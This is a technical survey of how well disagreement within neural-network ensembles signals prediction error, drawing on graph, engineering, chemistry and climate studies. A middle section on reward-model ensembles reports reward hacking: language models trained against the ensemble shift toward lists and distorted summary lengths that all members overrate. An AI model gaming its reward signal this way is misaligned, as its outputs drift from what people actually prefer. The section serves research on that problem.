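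Vieira and colleagues call the lack of disagreement between ensemble members "epistemic collapse". In classification, the mutual information rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum, which is the logarithm of the number of classes. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because the image classifiers of Fort and colleagues probably reached only about 3% of this maximum on images of house numbers. The test with replaced variances is more convincing because it measures what the disagreement adds to the prediction.

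Vieira and colleagues also used two datasets to test whether the ensemble helps under distribution shift. They trained on nodes in sparsely connected neighbourhoods and tested on nodes in dense ones. On Artnetviews, the share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, yet its gain in likelihood over a single network stayed below 3%. On Tolokers2, the gain was below 1%.

The clearest failure was on PEMS, where both the single network and the ensemble scored worse than the constant prediction. Their speed estimates were more accurate than the constant, but their predicted variances were far too small. A Gaussian process defined on the road network scored 0.98, and its uncertainty grew with distance from the measured points. A Bayesian version of the graph network scored 1.32, but it had half as many hidden units and a specially scaled prior, so the comparison does not isolate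 the effect of Bayesian training.

### Why message passing limits disagreement

Vieira and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on smoothness. Message passing tends to give neighbouring nodes similar predictions. If all members also fit the labelled nodes, they have little room to disagree at the nodes in between. To make this precise, they measure the roughness of predictions z by the sum of squared differences across links:

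$$\mathcal{E}(z)=\sum_{\text{links } (i,j)}(z_i-z_j)^2.$$

Let ρ be an upper limit on the average roughness of the trained networks' predictions, and let E_min be the lowest roughness that any function fitting the labels can have. If every network fits the labels exactly, then

$$\text{total variance over all nodes}\le\frac{\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

The number λ depends only on the graph and on which nodes have labels. It is small when some nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones.

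In a chain of three nodes whose ends are labelled 0 and 2, the smoothest prediction for the middle node is 1, which gives a roughness of 2. A network that predicts 1 + d has a roughness of 2 + 2d². If the average roughness is at most 2.5, the average of d² is at most 0.25, and so is the variance of the middle prediction. Here λ is 2. For a chain of ten unlabelled nodes attached to one labelled node, λ is about 0.022, so the same excess over the minimum roughness allows much more disagreement.

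The theorem limits disagreement only if ρ is small. Vieira and colleagues support that assumption with an earlier result that roughness shrinks with each layer when the weights are small enough, but training does not guarantee small weights. Their explanation covers only predictions for nodes, so it does not account for the small gains on both molecular datasets. It also does not show that the agreement is wrong, because if neighbouring nodes have similar values, smoothness is useful knowledge and should reduce uncertainty. On PEMS, however, the members' agreement did not improve a bad variance estimate.

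### Members that share a pretrained model

In many applications, all members start from the same pretrained network and differ only in a new output layer, the order of the fine-tuning data, or both. In the two-weight model, a shared start can remove the spread entirely. If every member starts from the weights (1.2, 0.4), training on y = 2 at (1, 1) moves each to (1.4, 0.6), so they agree everywhere. In deep networks, small differences during training can still grow, as in the chest X-ray classifiers of Zech and colleagues, which shared their pretrained weights but often gave very different probabilities.

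The shared network can also discard the information that makes an input unfamiliar. If its weights are fixed and it gives a new input the same internal features as a training example, each output layer must make the same prediction for both. If all members fit the training example, they therefore agree on the new input too, however many output layers the ensemble has. Fine-tuning the whole network weakens this limit, but the members still start from the distinctions the network learned in pretraining.

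A reward model, trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, scores a language model's answers. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers or to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Both uses favour answers that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members overrate different answers.

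In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. One kind of ensemble combined five reward models from different pretraining runs, and the other combined five from the same pretraining run with different fine-tuning seeds.

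Eisenstein and colleagues first had to make the ensemble members' scores comparable. The training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to both scores doesn't change it. If one member scores two answers 1 and 3 and another scores them 6 and 8, their preferences are identical, but the variance between their scores is 6.25 for each answer. The researchers added a small penalty that keeps the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

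The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. On a summarisation task, the largest models had a mean accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time. A model's top answer got higher scores from other models in the same pretraining run than from models in different runs, so models from the same run shared some errors.

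For summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to judge how often the chosen summary beat the original language model's output. Summaries chosen by single reward models won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for fine-tuning ensembles and 90% for pretraining ensembles. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore gave less than half the gain of the pretraining ensembles. The pretraining seed also changed which part of the text corpus each model saw, so the result does not show how much of the advantage came from initialisation.

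The benefit came mostly from averaging the members' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of those scores from the average, which penalises answers on which the members disagree. This penalty generally did about as well as the plain average, and slightly better for smaller models on summaries.

Even pretraining ensembles did not prevent reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length under one reward and became short and vague under another that rewarded factual accuracy. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so neither their average score nor their disagreement revealed the problem.

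*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this result mathematically. If the members' errors average out to zero, a language model trained on the ensemble's reward approaches the model that training on the true reward would produce. A bias shared by the members remains in the average reward, so the language model approaches the model that this biased reward would produce.

Other work on fine-tuned language models has the same limitation. Jain and Bates found that changing the seed caused more variation than resampling the data in a fine-tuned news classifier. But every network started from the same language model, so neither kind of variation could reveal an error that came from pretraining.

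### A bumper beam in a crash

Scientific and engineering uses allow a more direct test, because researchers can often compare predictions with a detailed simulation. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* uses the thicknesses of a steel bumper beam's two parts to predict how the beam deforms. It uses 85 simulations for training and five for testing, and follows one point on the beam over 101 time steps.

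The members of the ten-network ensemble had an average error of 2.89%, compared with 4.50% for Monte Carlo dropout. But the ensemble's band of two standard deviations contained the simulated position only 42.2% of the time, against a target of about 95%. The small number of networks explains little of this shortfall, because a band estimated from ten networks would have contained the simulated position about 90% of the time if that position had been distributed like an eleventh network's prediction.

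In two of the five tests, coverage was 5% and 6%, because nearly all the members agreed closely on the same wrong curve. In the other three, it was between 65% and 67%. The study attributes the difference to one badly trained member, whose error was 6.69%, compared with about 2.5% for each of the others. If nine members agreed exactly, a tenth 9 mm away would produce a band 11 mm wide, about the width observed. The same three tests also have a listed thickness above the stated range of designs, so extrapolation may have contributed.

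Dropout covered the simulated position at every time step, but its bands were nearly twice as wide as the ensemble's, averaging 13.75 mm against 7.65 mm. Their width varied little between tests, so dropout may simply have had a more suitable overall scale. The study did not rescale either method on held-out data. Neighbouring time steps are closely related, so five curves at one point provide much less evidence than 505 separate checks would. The study shows that independently seeded networks can agree on a wrong answer in a realistic engineering problem, but not how often this happens or that dropout is generally better.

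### Airflow over cars

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a paper by engineers at NVIDIA, tested such a correction on a much larger problem. The engineers trained five networks on 3,252 fastback cars to predict air pressure and friction over the surface. They tested the ensemble on 100 new fastbacks and on 100 cars of each of two other body styles. They used another 100 fastbacks to fit a single multiplier for the ensemble's standard deviation in each predicted field.

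| Test cars | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage after rescaling | Rank correlation of disagreement and error | Detection of the new body style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastback | 68.1% | 95.4% | 0.55 | – |
| Notchback | 66.2% | 94.7% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Estateback | 66.6% | 94.7% | 0.56 | 0.88 |

The last column is the probability that a car of the new style has higher average disagreement than a fastback, so 0.5 is chance.

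Uncorrected intervals from only five networks would cover the truth only about 85% of the time, even if the truth behaved like a sixth network's prediction. The rest of the shortfall means that errors were larger than the differences between networks. The correction factors ranged from 2.6 to 3.4 and worked almost as well on the new body styles as on fastbacks.

Disagreement was moderately good at showing where on a car the prediction was wrong, but it increased too little with the change of shape. The pressure error was 35% larger on estatebacks than on fastbacks, while the disagreement about pressure was only 11% larger. Multiplying all the standard deviations by the same factor cannot correct this mismatch.

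Uncertainty about the surface also did not translate reliably into uncertainty about drag, the quantity engineers often need. If one treats the uncertainty at each point as independent, most of it cancels when adding up the forces. Calculating drag separately from each ensemble member's prediction preserved the correlations between points and gave standard deviations 15 to 22 times larger. Neither calculation reliably identified the cars with the largest drag errors.

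The correction factor depends on the problem. The engineers did not test ensembles on their other datasets, but dropout needed factors of 3.6 to 5.0 for cars and only about 1.2 for airfoils. When they tested dropout on airfoils at angles to the airflow outside the training range, typical errors were about twice the rescaled standard deviations. A user of either method would need held-out data to set the factor for each new problem, and even that may not be enough if the inputs later shift.

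### Energies and forces between atoms

Disagreement tracked errors better in a study of interatomic potentials, models that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. *Bayesian Neural Networks Versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) compared ensembles of five small networks with two versions of variational inference. The study used 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide, with quantum-mechanical calculations as the reference, and repeated the training with about a fifth of the data.

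The table gives the results for energy, with errors and standard deviations in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. "Variational" is the version that treats every weight as an independent Gaussian. The calibration error compares the intended and actual coverage of intervals at many confidence levels.

| Training data and method | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error | Average standard deviation | Calibration error | Rank correlation with error |
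|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data, ensemble | 6 | 9 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Full data, variational | 21 | 39 | 41 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Reduced data, ensemble | 35 | 291 | 46 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Reduced data, variational | 54 | 259 | 115 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

With less data, the ensemble's average standard deviation rose about fourfold and its mean absolute error almost sixfold. The members' disagreement increased, as it should, but somewhat less than the error did.

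The log-likelihood is stronger evidence. The large root-mean-square error with reduced data shows that a few predictions were very wrong. Any method with errors of this size that gave every structure the same variance would have a negative log-likelihood of at least 0.18, in units based on electronvolts, but the ensemble's was −3.3. Its networks had no variance output, so its uncertainty came entirely from their disagreement, which must have been much larger for the worst predictions.

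The ranking was still far from perfect. Of the quarter of structures with the highest disagreement, 55% were also in the quarter with the largest errors, compared with the 25% expected by chance. With the full data, this overlap was 42%. The calibration error doubled when data were scarce, and Farris and colleagues did not rescale the intervals.

The ensemble was less accurate than the variational networks in some tests. With reduced data, its root-mean-square error for forces was 2.64 electronvolts per ångström, compared with 1.43 and 1.65 for the variational networks. On QM7, a more varied set of small organic molecules, its root-mean-square error for energy was also slightly higher, but its rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.44, compared with 0.11 and 0.15. This correlation was similar to the one for titanium dioxide, which makes it less likely that titanium dioxide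 is a special case. Both tests used networks with only two hidden layers of 15 units, so they don't show whether disagreement would be as informative in a large network.

### El Niño in a changing climate

McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, varied the training data and kept the test data the same. They trained three ensembles of 100 networks to predict El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of a recurring variation in tropical Pacific temperature. Each network predicted which of four categories the ocean would be in during each of the next 24 months. All the data came from one climate model's simulations of the years 1850 to 2100. One ensemble was trained on data up to 1949, another on data up to 2024 and the third on data up to 2098.

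Disagreement here is the variance of the predicted probabilities, summed over categories. On test data from before 1950, it was lower for the ensembles with more training data, as expected of epistemic uncertainty. As the simulated ocean became less like the past from about 2040, disagreement and prediction errors rose together, and both rose more in the two ensembles not trained on those decades. The comparison is informative because all three ensembles received the same inputs.

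The networks' own uncertainty was not the same warning sign, because the average entropy of their predictions fell slightly for forecasts more than about ten months ahead, even though their errors grew. This differs from the image results of Abe and colleagues, where disagreement added almost no information about shift beyond the members' own uncertainty. McAfee and Barnes suggest that disagreement is especially useful in problems like this, where the outcome is hard to predict even with full knowledge.

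Disagreement predicted the size of the errors poorly. It rose by similar amounts for all starting conditions, but performance worsened most for forecasts that started from La Niña. Disagreement also rose most for the shortest forecasts, but the relative increase in error was larger for some forecasts five to ten months ahead.

The averaged probabilities needed correcting even without climate change. The individual networks were well calibrated, so averaging them made the ensemble underconfident in forecasts up to about three months ahead. The ensemble was more accurate than any member, but its log-likelihood was worse than the best member's. Temperature scaling largely fixed this.

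The training and test data came from the same climate model, so the study can show that disagreement between the networks responds to a shift within that model, but not whether this disagreement would reveal differences between the model and the real ocean.
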